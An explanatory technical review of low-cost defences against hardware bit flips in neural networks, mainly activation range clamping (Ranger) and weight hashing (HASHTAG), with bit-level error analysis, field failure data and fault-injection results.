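# Range restriction and weight hashing as low-cost defences against hardware faults in neural networks

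## What happens when a bit flips inside a running neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The computer stores every number as binary digits. Occasionally, a hardware fault changes a digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is called a bit flip. Most flips do no harm, but some make the network return a wrong answer while the machine keeps running and reports no error. This is called silent data corruption (SDC).

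The classical protection is to run three copies of the hardware and take a vote. This multiplies the cost of the machine, so researchers have looked for cheaper defences that exploit the way neural networks compute. Range restriction keeps the network's intermediate values within limits that its developers record or learn before deployment. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a version designed to correct random errors in computation. Weight hashing compares a short signature of the network's stored numbers with a trusted copy. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) presents a version designed to detect deliberate tampering with those numbers. The two defences address different faults, which differ first in where in the machine the bit flips.

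### Inference, and where the numbers sit

Training a neural network sets its learned numbers, and running the trained network on new inputs is called inference. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned number called a weight, adds up the products and another learned number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is called an activation. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. For example, with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1 − 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.35, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the first weight were −0.5, the sum would be −1.65 and the activation would be zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

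The network reuses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time and then discards them. A convolutional network, the kind of image model used in most early tests of both defences, also applies the same small block of weights across the whole image, so a single weight enters many sums even within one inference.

Large networks do not fit on the processor chip. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2024) describes the usual layout, in which a separate main memory (DRAM) holds the weights and any intermediate results that overflow the chip, small on-chip memories (SRAM) act as buffers, and many arithmetic units work in parallel. A weight travels from DRAM through a buffer to a multiplier. The product is added to a running sum, and the finished activation is stored in a buffer or in DRAM until the next layer needs it. A bit can flip at any of these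 stages. A flip in a multiplier makes one sum wrong, while a flip in the DRAM copy of a weight affects every later inference that reads the weight, until something overwrites it.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Many current networks use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and seven mantissa bits m for the fraction. An ordinary value is

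x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The number 0.5 is 2^(−1), so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its mantissa bits are all zero. Flipping one bit at a time gives very different results:

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | Stored exponent afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 126 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (worth 128) | 254 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Next exponent bit (worth 64) | 62 | 2^(−65), about 2.7 × 10^(−20) |
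| Lowest exponent bit (worth 1) | 127 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 126 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 126 | about 0.504 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a flip changes a value, depending on which bit flips. Flipping the exponent bit worth 2^p multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2^p, so the potential damage grows very rapidly with the bit's position. Flipping one mantissa bit changes the value by at most half, and even flipping all seven changes it by less than its own size. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the value towards zero, so the error can be no larger than the value itself, but a flip from 0 to 1 has no such limit.

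A flip in the top exponent bit is likely to go from 0 to 1, the dangerous direction, because that bit is 0 in every bfloat16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, including nearly all the weights of a typical trained network. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent with ones, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result.

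The largest error a bit flip can cause is much smaller in integer formats than in floating point. To save memory and energy, developers often quantize a trained network, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers (int8). *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes the usual scheme. Each layer has a step size, equal to its largest weight divided by 127, and the computer stores each weight as a whole number of steps in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 4, while flipping the top bit, which also carries the sign, gives 5 − 128 = −123. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.635, one step is 0.005, and flipping the top bit turns a weight of 0.025 into −0.615. The weight now has the wrong sign and is almost as large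 as any in the layer, but it is still far smaller than the 10^38 that a flip can produce in floating point.

Chen and colleagues ran their own experiments in a third format, fixed-point, with 32 bits and later with 16. In this format too, each bit has a fixed value, so a flip adds or subtracts a set amount whatever the original number was. In their 16-bit version, which keeps two bits for the fraction, the lowest bit is worth 0.25 and the highest ones are worth thousands. Results from one format therefore do not necessarily apply to another.

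Rakin and colleagues showed that the damage from bit flips in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, depends heavily on the number format of its weights. Flipping the most significant exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight could make the floating-point version useless, while 100 random flips in the 8-bit version lowered accuracy by 0.6%.

### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

A corrupted value affects the result only if the error reaches the output. ReLU stops some errors because it returns zero when a fault makes a sum hugely negative, as it does for many healthy sums. A hugely positive value passes through, and the next layer multiplies it by its weights and spreads it over many units. For a classifier to change its answer, the error must raise a wrong label's score above the right one's, which large errors often do and small ones rarely do. In a network that outputs a quantity,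 a large error can change the result drastically. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a single fault changed a driving model's steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47 degrees.

The damage from random bit flips depends a lot on luck. Ko and colleagues injected them into the bfloat16 weights and activations of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and repeated the test 100 times at each error rate. At one flip per billion bits, accuracy hardly changed. At one per hundred million, most runs stayed reasonably accurate, but in some, accuracy fell towards zero. At one per ten million, most runs were useless. The two language models in the same test failed at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower.

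### Random transient faults and deliberate persistent ones

Flips in the arithmetic circuits usually have physical causes. Chen and colleagues list strikes by high-energy particles such as neutrons, variation between transistors, and repeated heating and cooling. Such a fault, called a transient fault or soft error, corrupts one computation but does no lasting damage, so running the same input again gives the right answer. The fault hits a bit at random, and the flip is usually harmless.

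A persistent fault is a changed value in memory. A particle hitting a memory cell can cause one by chance, but security researchers worry about deliberate ones. Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, which exploits electrical interference between cells. As Lee and colleagues point out, it needs no physical access to the machine. For several years researchers demonstrated it mainly on the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first such attack on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) with GDDR6 memory. GPUs run most large networks, and the flips cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. The demonstration did not cover HBM, the stacked memory used in the largest accelerators.

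In 2019, Rakin and colleagues introduced the progressive bit-flip attack, a method for choosing which bits to flip when an attacker can flip only a few. It relies on gradients, which measure how strongly the network's error (its loss) responds to a small change in each weight. Training uses gradients to lower the loss, whereas the attack uses them to look for the stored bit whose flip would raise it most. The attack flips that bit, then repeats the search on the damaged network. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18 cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

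Javaheripi and Koushanfar later ran the same attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers. The average number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing ranged from 3 for MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, to 90 for VGG11. Most of the chosen flips changed the sign of a weight, as in the earlier example of 5 becoming −123. By contrast with these attacks, 100 random flips lowered the same ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Testing a defence only against random faults therefore shows little about how well it would resist attacks, and vice versa.

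### What operators find in their machines

Companies that run the largest clusters have published evidence that hardware corrupts computations in practice. In an engineering post, Meta (2025) reported about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particle strikes. Meta blames denser circuits in AI accelerators. The post doesn't give a time span or explain how faults were counted, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

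In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Fifteen of the incidents were silent, meaning they caused no visible failure. The overall rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. It fell as engineers removed bad devices, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second. *SDCs in the Wild*, a companion study by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a similar frequency at Google, which saw an event every one to two weeks in its clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips.

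Lei and colleagues attribute the incidents mainly to lasting hardware defects, which suggests that cosmic rays did not cause most of them. They could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it first occurred, though sometimes only after days. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and found that only a quarter had failed during testing before deployment, while 40% began to fail about a year into service. One device gave wrong results only when the inputs were in certain ranges. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. A GPU of this kind does not fit neatly into either category above, because it leaves the stored weights intact, as a transient fault does, but keeps corrupting computations until someone takes it out of service.

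Memory also fails, but its errors are usually easier to notice. Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware repair a limited number of flips and detect some larger errors it cannot repair. Ko and colleagues recount that during Meta's 54-day training run for the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, unrepairable memory errors caused 72 interruptions, an average of one every 18 hours. Those errors were noticed because they stopped the job. Lei and colleagues found a silent error, in which a single bit of an intermediate value changed after the GPU saved it to HBM and before it read it back, and ECC did not detect the change.

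These counts come from training, where operators can replay a computation and compare the results bit by bit. Inference runs on the same kind of hardware, but operators check it this way less often, and Meta warns that one faulty inference device can send wrong results to thousands of users. The published evidence on deliberate flips comes from laboratory demonstrations such as *GPUHammer*, which show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone attempts it.

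### How researchers measure a defence

Tests of both defences rely on fault injection, which here means causing faults on purpose in order to observe the result. For random faults the main measure is the SDC rate:

SDC rate = injected faults that change the output beyond a stated tolerance ÷ all injected faults

For a classifier, any change from the correct label counts as silent data corruption (SDC). For the two steering models in their study, Chen and colleagues used four tolerances, 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, and the same network can have a high SDC rate at 15 degrees but a low one at 120. The SDC rate is the probability that a fault, once it has occurred, corrupts the output. If a network has an SDC rate of 15% and the hardware suffers one fault per million inferences, users receive a wrong answer from these faults about once in 6.7 million inferences.

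The corresponding measure for attacks is the detection rate, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar define as the number of attacked models that the defence flags divided by the number of attack rounds. Because it counts models, a defence gets full credit for a model even if it detects only one of ten flipped bits. The false positive rate is the share of untouched models that the defence flags. Coverage is a looser term for the share of a stated set of faults that a defence corrects or detects, and it means little unless the set is known.

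Overhead is the extra computation, time or storage a defence requires. Chen and colleagues mainly count additional arithmetic operations, whereas Javaheripi and Koushanfar time the check and compare it with the time for one inference, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The acceptable overhead depends on the application. A self-driving car may need to process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds, and in Chen and colleagues' example, an object detector already takes 25.5 milliseconds. A defence could therefore slow the detector by less than 30%, even if no time is kept in reserve.

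### The two fault models

A fault model states which faults a defence has to handle and which its designers rule out. Chen and colleagues place the fault in the processor's arithmetic units and pipeline registers, the small stores that hold values between steps of a calculation. They assume that ECC or a similar check protects main memory, caches and the register file, that the control logic works, and that at most one transient fault occurs per inference. In their tests, they flipped one bit in the output of a randomly chosen operation, though they also ran a separate test with several flipped bits.

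Treating a fault as a single bit flip was a common simplification in 2020, but it looks weaker now. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in the individual logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns. Other faults produced infinities or NaNs, or set a value to zero.

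Javaheripi and Koushanfar instead assume an attacker who can change weights in DRAM. The attacker knows the network's design, its weights, their memory addresses and some of the training data. The attacker also knows which layers the defence checks and the algorithm it uses, but not the trusted hash values or the order in which the defence reads the weights to compute hashes. The defence stores both in on-chip SRAM, which the attacker cannot reach. Javaheripi and Koushanfar also expect the attacker to flip as few bits as possible, to save effort and avoid notice.

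They leave out random flips, arguing that even large numbers of them barely reduce accuracy. That is fair for 8-bit weights but doubtful for floating-point weights, since one in sixteen random flips in a bfloat16 number hits the top exponent bit.

Some real errors fall outside both fault models. The silent HBM error at ByteDance occurred in memory, which Chen and colleagues assume is protected, and it changed an intermediate value, which a hash of the weights does not cover.

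## How does clamping activations correct a fault?

Ranger replaces a wildly wrong activation with a moderately wrong one and relies on the rest of the network to tolerate the remaining error. It does not recover the value that a transient fault destroyed. Chen and colleagues, who presented the method at the dependable computing conference DSN in 2021, base it on two premises. The first is that most network operations are monotone, so a large error at the output requires a large error at its source. The second is that networks tolerate small errors. Their first draft, *Ranger* (2020), had already separated the many faults that a network tolerates without help from the few critical ones that change its output, and clamping is meant to turn critical faults into tolerable ones.

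### Why large errors do the damage

The first premise comes from an earlier paper, *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), which aims to find a network's critical bits, meaning those whose flip would corrupt the output. Flipping every bit in turn and rerunning the network each time would reliably find them, but this takes far too long for a large model, so *BinFI* looks for a mathematical shortcut.

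A function is monotone if its output either never falls or never rises as its input grows. The BinFI study traces the error that a fault adds to one number through the later operations. Multiplying by a weight of 0.5 turns an error of 8 into 4 and an error of 2 into 1, so the larger error stays larger. ReLU and pooling also keep this order. Pooling shrinks a grid of activations by replacing each small group with its maximum or average. Batch normalization, a rescaling step that helps training, is one fixed multiplication and one addition at inference. Softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, raises a label's probability whenever that label's score rises.

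Chaining these operations together gives what the study calls the error propagation function, EP. Its input is the error at the place of the fault, and its output is the resulting error in the network's answer. For two possible errors x and y in the same number, monotonicity gives

|EP(x)| ≥ |EP(y)| whenever x > y ≫ 0 or x < y ≪ 0

If two errors have the same sign and both lie well away from zero, the one that starts larger ends at least as large as the other. So if flipping a high bit doesn't change the answer, flipping a lower bit in the same direction shouldn't either. Each number then has a boundary between its critical higher bits and its harmless lower bits, which BinFI finds by binary search.

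Chen and colleagues checked this search against exhaustive fault injection, which flips every bit in a chosen set. On two steering models and two image classifiers, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits on average, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical were correct. It needed about a fifth as many injections as the exhaustive test. Errors in these networks therefore almost always keep their order, although the test was narrow. It used ten inputs per model, a sample of the operations in the larger networks, and only 100 values from the chosen operations of VGG16, a 16-layer classifier.

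The order does break in places. Some networks contain residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output, so an error can travel by two routes and partly cancel itself. The study illustrates this with the function

EP(x) = 100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 0.5 becomes −0.5, an error of 1.01 becomes only −0.01, and an error of 2 becomes 98. The function rises steadily above 1 but is not monotone near zero, so it is "approximately monotone" in the study's terms. The exceptions to monotonicity mostly involve small errors, which seldom change an answer.

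Shrinking an error does not reliably shrink its effect in networks that use local response normalization, an older technique that scales each activation according to its neighbours. On a version of the classifier AlexNet that used it, only 76.4% of the bits that BinFI marked as critical were actually critical. Flipping the rest did no harm, even though a smaller error in the same number had. By 2019 most new image networks used batch normalization instead.

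### How much error a network tolerates

Monotonicity implies that a boundary exists but not where it lies, so experiments are needed to find out whether a clamped error falls below it. The BinFI results vary widely between models. In the sampled part of VGG16, 9% of the bits were critical. In Nvidia's Dave steering model, the share was 53% with a tolerance of 5 degrees and 41% with a tolerance of 60 degrees. These figures are for 32-bit fixed-point numbers, whose highest bits are worth hundreds of thousands, so a large share of the flips caused enormous errors.

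*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly whether errors that stay within the normal range of activations matter. Most of the team worked at Intel, but one co-author, Karthik Pattabiraman, was also one of Ranger's inventors, so the test is not fully independent. The team recorded the normal range of each layer's activations in three image classifiers, then flipped single sign or exponent bits in 32-bit floating-point numbers and noted whether any activation left its layer's range.

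In ResNet-50, about 1.3% of bit flips in activations led to a wrong label. Practically all of those wrong labels came from runs in which some activation left its range, and the measured rate of wrong labels in the other runs was zero. For flips in weights, the rate in runs that stayed within range was about 5 in 100,000. Flips in mantissa bits produced no wrong labels. The second premise therefore holds up well for single flips in floating-point classifiers, but it may not hold for steering models or other number formats.

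### Recording the limits and inserting the clamps

To set Ranger's limits, the developer runs the trained network without faults on about 20% of its training data and records the smallest and largest output of each activation layer. This is done once, before deployment, and doesn't change the weights. For a layer that uses ReLU, the lower limit is normally zero. Some other functions have built-in limits. Tanh, for example, always returns a value between −1 and 1.

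The developer then adds two operators after each activation layer, a maximum and a minimum:

clamp(x) = min(max(x, low), high)

With limits of 0 and 10, clamping leaves 7 unchanged, lowers 1,026 to 10, and raises −3 to 0. If the correct value lies within the limits, clamping never increases the error, because it moves an outlying value towards the range that contains the correct one. It also caps the error of each clamped activation at the difference between the two limits, however large the original fault was.

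Separate limits for each layer matter because the normal range of activations varies widely between layers. Geissler and colleagues found that the largest normal activation ranged from about 20 to 360 across the layers of VGG-16, and from about 1 to 45 in ResNet-50. An older remedy, ReLU6, caps every activation at 6. In an already trained VGG-16, it would clip many healthy values along with the faulty ones.

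*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) helps explain mathematically why any ceiling is useful. Plain ReLU passes large positive errors on, so its output error has no upper bound, whereas functions that level off, such as tanh, keep the error within a fixed bound. Ranger makes ReLU level off too, at a value the trained network rarely or never exceeds in normal use.

Clamping only the activation layers can miss faults in the operations between them, so Ranger extends the limits to certain operations that follow an activation layer. Pooling and reshaping keep the same limits, because pooling takes the maximum or average of values already within them and reshaping only rearranges values. A concatenation joins the outputs of several layers, so Ranger uses the lowest minimum and highest maximum of their limits to avoid clamping correct values from any of them. Joining a layer limited to 0–10 with one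 limited to 0–50 gives limits of 0–50, so a faulty value in the first layer's part of the joined data can now reach 50.

In outline, the algorithm is:

```
run the fault-free network on about 20% of the training data
for each activation layer:
    record low and high, its smallest and largest output

for each operation, in the order the network runs them:
    if it is an activation layer:
        use its recorded low and high
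    else if it is pooling or reshape after a clamped operation:
        use the low and high of that operation
    else if it is a concatenation of clamped operations:
        low  = the lowest of their lows
        high = the highest of their highs
    else:
        leave it unchanged and go to the next operation
    add after it:  output = min(max(output, low), high)
```

Convolutions fall under the last "else", as do fully connected layers, where every unit takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. Their results can exceed the limits of their inputs even without a fault. For example, ten inputs of 10, each with a weight of 0.5, add up to 50. When a fault corrupts such a sum, the clamp after the next activation layer limits the error.

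### The pooling example

Chen and colleagues use a small example to show what the extension adds. A network has a pooling step between two ReLU layers, whose upper limits are 10 and 1,000 respectively. The pooling step should return 2, but a fault flips the bit worth 1,024, so it returns 1,026.

Suppose first that only the ReLU layers have clamps. The clamp on the first ReLU has already run, so it cannot correct the fault. The clamp on the second ReLU has a limit of 1,000, so it reduces the faulty value from 1,026 to 1,000. The correct value was 2, so the error shrinks only from 1,024 to 998.

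If the pooling step inherits the first layer's limit, the clamp immediately cuts the value to 10. This reduces the error to 8, less than a hundredth of what it was.

In the example, the value reaches the second ReLU unchanged. In most networks, a convolution would first multiply the 1,026 by many different weights and spread the damage over many units before the next clamp acted, which is another reason to clamp early. The hundredfold gap between the two limits is wider than the gaps Geissler and colleagues measured, but they found an eighteenfold difference between layers of VGG-16.

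Intel's version of the method did not close this gap. OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision* describes an experimental feature of OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks. The feature used the same minimum and maximum operators but placed them only after activation layers, and by default it took the limits from just 300 images. UBC ECE's *Transforming Hardware Faults in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a news article from the inventors' university, cites OpenVINO's adoption of Ranger as evidence of practical use, but OpenVINO's *Legacy Features and Components* lists the tool that contained the feature as discontinued from version 2024.0.

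### Correction without detection

Many protections against hardware faults detect an error and then repeat the computation, but Ranger does neither. It applies minimum and maximum operators to every activation it covers on every run, whether or not a fault has occurred. The operators leave values within range unchanged and pull outlying ones back, and the inference continues.

Clamping suits applications with tight deadlines. The object detector mentioned earlier could not process a camera frame twice before the next one arrived. A clamp instead adds a small amount of work to every frame, whether or not there is a fault to correct.

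In the previous section's example, a fault changed a steering model's output from 156.58 degrees to −46.47. With Ranger in place, the same fault changed it to 156.91 degrees. Ranger corrected the output only approximately, but the remaining error of 0.33 degrees is far below even the 5-degree tolerance used in the BinFI tests.

On a machine with a lasting defect, such as the faulty GPUs that ByteDance found, a clamp may keep hiding the symptoms while the device goes on corrupting computations, so the operator gets no warning. Geissler and colleagues used the same limits to detect faults, counting every activation outside them as an alarm. For flips in the activations of ResNet-50, 98% of the alarms coincided with a wrong label in the unprotected network. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, more of the alarms were unnecessary because the network often gave the right label despite the outlying value. An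 operator could log these alarms while still clamping the values, which would keep the speed of Ranger and add a record of suspect hardware.

Such an alarm differs from HASHTAG's check, which uses a hash of the weights. If someone flips a bit in a stored weight, a clamp can limit the resulting activations but leaves the weight wrong. The hash can reveal the change even when every activation looks normal.

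### Where the reasoning stops

The clamped value is usually still wrong. In the pooling example, the network continues with 10 instead of 2, and 10 is the strongest response that the first layer gave during profiling. If that unit responds to wheels, the later layers now receive the strongest possible sign of a wheel instead of a faint one. The method relies on the other units, which are still correct, to outweigh the clamped value. Zero might sometimes be a better replacement than the limit, and a later section discusses this choice.

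Clamping does not correct errors that stay within the limits. With limits of 0 and 10, a fault that turns 2 into 6, or 9 into nearly 0, is left unchanged. In floating point such errors seem to do little harm, as the ResNet-50 test showed, because the dangerous bit flips produce numbers far outside the normal range.

An int8 network offers no such separation. Developers commonly choose the step size so that the 8-bit codes just cover the expected activations, which leaves hardly any codes outside the limits. If 127 steps cover the range from 0 to 10, the network stores 2 as about 25 steps. Flipping the bit worth 64 gives 89 steps, or about 7, which is within the limits, so the clamp leaves it unchanged. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) encountered this overlap when comparing several defences in simulation. In its int8 network, Ranger's limits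 followed the range of the number format, and Ranger performed no differently from a simpler baseline that clamped weights and activations to the ranges seen in training.

Floating point has a different weakness, the special value NaN. Any greater-than or less-than comparison between NaN and a number is false, so a rule that replaces x only if it is above the upper limit or below the lower one leaves NaN in place. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) identifies stored parameters as particularly risky when they are between 1 and 2, where a flip in the top exponent bit can produce NaN. Most weights are smaller than 1, but activations are often larger, and Geissler and colleagues note that a single flip can produce NaN more easily in activations. They treated infinities and NaNs as errors that a system can detect but not clamp, and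 assumed that it would rerun the input or switch to a backup. Chen and colleagues did not face this problem in their tests because they used fixed-point numbers, which cannot represent NaN.

Ranger does not protect the last fully connected layer. Its outputs are the scores that decide the answer, and no later layer can reduce an error in them. Suppose the right label has a score of 12 and the highest score seen during profiling was 30. If a fault raised a wrong label's score to 1,000, clamping would lower it to 30, and the wrong label would still win. The same reduction earlier in the network might well have been enough to correct the fault.

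Chen and colleagues therefore exclude this layer. In VGG16 it accounts for 0.0047% of the values that a fault could hit, so a random fault seldom lands there. To protect this layer too, a designer could compute it twice and compare the results, which would take a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat the whole inference.

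## How well does clamping work against random faults, and what does it cost?

In its inventors' tests, Ranger cut the share of faults that changed a classifier's answer from about one in seven to less than one in 200. Most later tests also found that clamping helps, but the gains were smaller when the injected faults more closely resembled real hardware faults.

### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested eight convolutional networks. Six classify images: LeNet for handwritten digits, AlexNet for small photographs, VGG11 for traffic signs, and VGG16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet for ImageNet. The other two, Nvidia's Dave and a model from the driving company Comma.ai, steer a car from camera images.

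The team used TensorFI, a tool that injects faults into programs written with the TensorFlow library. In each trial, the tool flipped one random bit in the output of one random operation, such as a convolution or a pooling step, then let the network finish. Values were 32-bit fixed-point numbers. Each network processed ten inputs that it handled correctly without faults. The team ran 5,000 trials per network, or 3,000 for the slower ImageNet networks. They then repeated the experiment with 16-bit numbers and, for four of the networks, with two to five flips at once.

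| Networks and faults | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34-fold |
| Comma steering model, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50-fold |
| Dave steering model, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8-fold |
| All eight networks, 16-bit numbers, one flip | 15.11% | 0.93% | 16-fold |
| LeNet and ResNet, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% | 55-fold |
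| Both steering models, two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% | 8.4-fold |

In LeNet, the rate fell from about 20% to zero. Chen and colleagues also report the classifier result as 97.05% coverage, meaning that Ranger corrected 97.05% of the faults that would otherwise have changed the answer. The same calculation for Dave gives only 64%.

The multiple flips landed in separate values, not in neighbouring bits of one value. With Ranger in place, the classifiers' SDC rate hardly changed as the number of flips grew, because the clamps act on every outlying value in the same way, however many there are. The steering models' rate did rise. They have to produce an accurate number, and the errors that remain after clamping can add up, whereas a classifier only needs the right label to score highest.

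Without clamping, how often a fault causes a wrong label depends heavily on the number format. When Geissler and colleagues flipped a random bit of a 32-bit floating-point activation, only 1.3% to 1.6% of the flips led to a wrong label in their three classifiers. In ResNet-50, 96% of those wrong labels came from a single bit position, the top exponent bit. A 32-bit fixed-point number has several high bits that can each cause a huge error, so a random flip causes a wrong label more often. The 34-fold reduction was measured in fixed point, so it starts from a much higher error rate than a floating-point network would have.

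### Why the Dave model gained least

Clamping leaves small errors behind, and Dave's final step magnifies them. Dave computes its steering angle in radians by taking the arctangent of its last sum, which converts a slope into an angle. The arctangent of 0 is 0 degrees and the arctangent of 1 is 45 degrees, so an error of 1 in that sum can change the steering angle by 45 degrees. The Comma model outputs degrees directly, so an error of 1 in its output changes the angle by one degree.

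Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new Dave model that outputs degrees. With Ranger, 2.23% of faults moved the steering by more than 120 degrees, down from 4.01% in the original model. The new model's average steering error without faults was also slightly lower, at 2.65 degrees instead of 3.15.

Chen and colleagues report that Ranger cut the SDC rate of the steering models from 23.76% to 2.49%. These figures seem to use the retrained Dave model instead of the original, since 23.76% is exactly the average of Comma's 24.98% and the retrained Dave's 22.54%. Averaging the two original models gives 22.70% without Ranger and 3.92% with it, which is about a sixfold reduction, compared with more than ninefold for the reported figures.

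### Accuracy without faults

Clamping could do harm if it cut healthy values that exceeded the range seen during profiling. Chen and colleagues checked this on validation data they had not used to set the limits. Accuracy stayed the same in seven of the eight networks and rose by 0.004 percentage points in SqueezeNet, which is two images in 50,000. In VGG16, healthy values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Geissler and colleagues saw no activation go outside its limits in their fault-free runs.

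These results hold for limits set at the highest value recorded. Tighter limits correct more faults but reduce accuracy, as explained in the next section.

### What the clamps cost

Chen and colleagues report that Ranger increases the number of floating-point operations by 0.530% on average, ranging from 0.097% for VGG16 to 1.583% for SqueezeNet. They prefer this measure because it does not depend on the machine. Running time rose by more in their GPU tests, where the average inference took 9.41 milliseconds without Ranger and 9.64 with it, an increase of about 2.4%.

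Counting operations understates how much clamping slows a network down, because it leaves out the time spent moving data. A convolution that applies 3 × 3 blocks of weights to 64 input channels needs 576 multiplications and about as many additions for each value it produces. Clamping that value takes one minimum and one maximum, which adds less than 0.2% to the operation count. But a GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can move data. If the clamp runs as a separate step, the GPU has to fetch every activation from memory and write it back, which takes far longer than comparing it with the limits. Ranger's TensorFlow version adds the minimum and the maximum as two separate operators, so the GPU may have to do this twice.

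A developer can avoid most of this by fusing the clamp with the activation function, so that both run in one step while the value is still in the processor. ReLU already computes max(x, 0), so a fused version, min(max(x, 0), high), needs only one more comparison and no extra memory access. In PyTorch, another widely used library, Geissler and colleagues ran Ranger as a single clamp operation. They did not publish a timing comparison of clamping methods because the results depended too much on how well the library handled each one.

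Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, built the limit into the network from the start by training it with ReLU6, an activation function that caps every value at 6. They reported no increase in inference time. However, the developer has to train a new network, whereas Ranger works on an existing one.

Even without fusion, a 2.4% increase is small for most uses. It would add about 0.6 milliseconds per camera frame to the object detector in the earlier example, which has 7.5 milliseconds to spare. Preparing a network also takes little time. Profiling VGG16, the largest of the eight, took about an hour, and inserting the clamps took 46 seconds on average. The stored limits are two numbers per activation layer, which is negligible next to VGG16's 500 megabytes.

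### Limits of the original tests

Thousands of trials keep the margins of error to at most about 1.8 percentage points, but those margins account only for chance in where each fault lands, not for the choice of inputs. Each network was tested on only ten inputs, all of which it already handled correctly. A fault can more easily change the label of an image that the network only just classifies correctly, and ten images may include few or none of these.

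The injected faults were also simple. TensorFI changes the result of a finished operation, as though the fault had affected only the arithmetic. A real fault can instead hit the circuits that schedule work or compute memory addresses, and it can corrupt many values at once. Chen and colleagues' fault model excludes control logic and memory. Their results therefore measure how well Ranger corrects wrong values in a network's calculations, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a machine protected by Ranger would still go wrong.

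### Tests with floating-point numbers and stored weights

Geissler and colleagues examined some of the same questions with more images, using 1,000 from ImageNet. They flipped either one or ten bits per image, choosing only sign and exponent bits so that more of the faults would matter. With ten flips in the activations, unprotected networks mislabelled at least 32% of the images. Ranger was very effective against these faults in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but less so in AlexNet. AlexNet has the fewest layers of the three, so it may dilute a clamped value less.

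Ranger did much worse against bit flips in stored weights, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A convolution applies each weight across the whole image, so one corrupted weight can push a whole grid of activations out of range. Clamping then sets many of them to the upper limit, which sends a strong false signal to the next layer. Setting the out-of-range values to zero worked much better, for reasons explained in the next section. Ranger was not designed for these persistent faults, but an operator whose memory lacks ECC would face them.

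Geissler and colleagues leave infinities and NaNs out of their SDC rates. With a single fault per image, these occurred in about 3% of runs in VGG-16 and AlexNet, and clamping made them only slightly less frequent.

The same team studied which mistakes faults caused in a ResNet-50 they had retrained on traffic-camera images. Faults in activations most often made the network mistake a road user for background, which could lead an automated car to ignore someone in its path. The clamping methods reduced these dangerous mistakes by at least the same proportion as harmless ones, so the remaining errors were no more dangerous on average.

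Two later studies of faults in stored parameters had different results. One of them, *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, covers flips in the top exponent bit of floating-point parameters. Such a flip gave a mean error rate of 35.45% with ReLU, compared with 17.85% and 15.02% with two activation functions that have a built-in upper limit on their output. Most of the remaining errors with those two functions came from parameters between 1 and 2, where the flip is likely to produce NaN (not a number).

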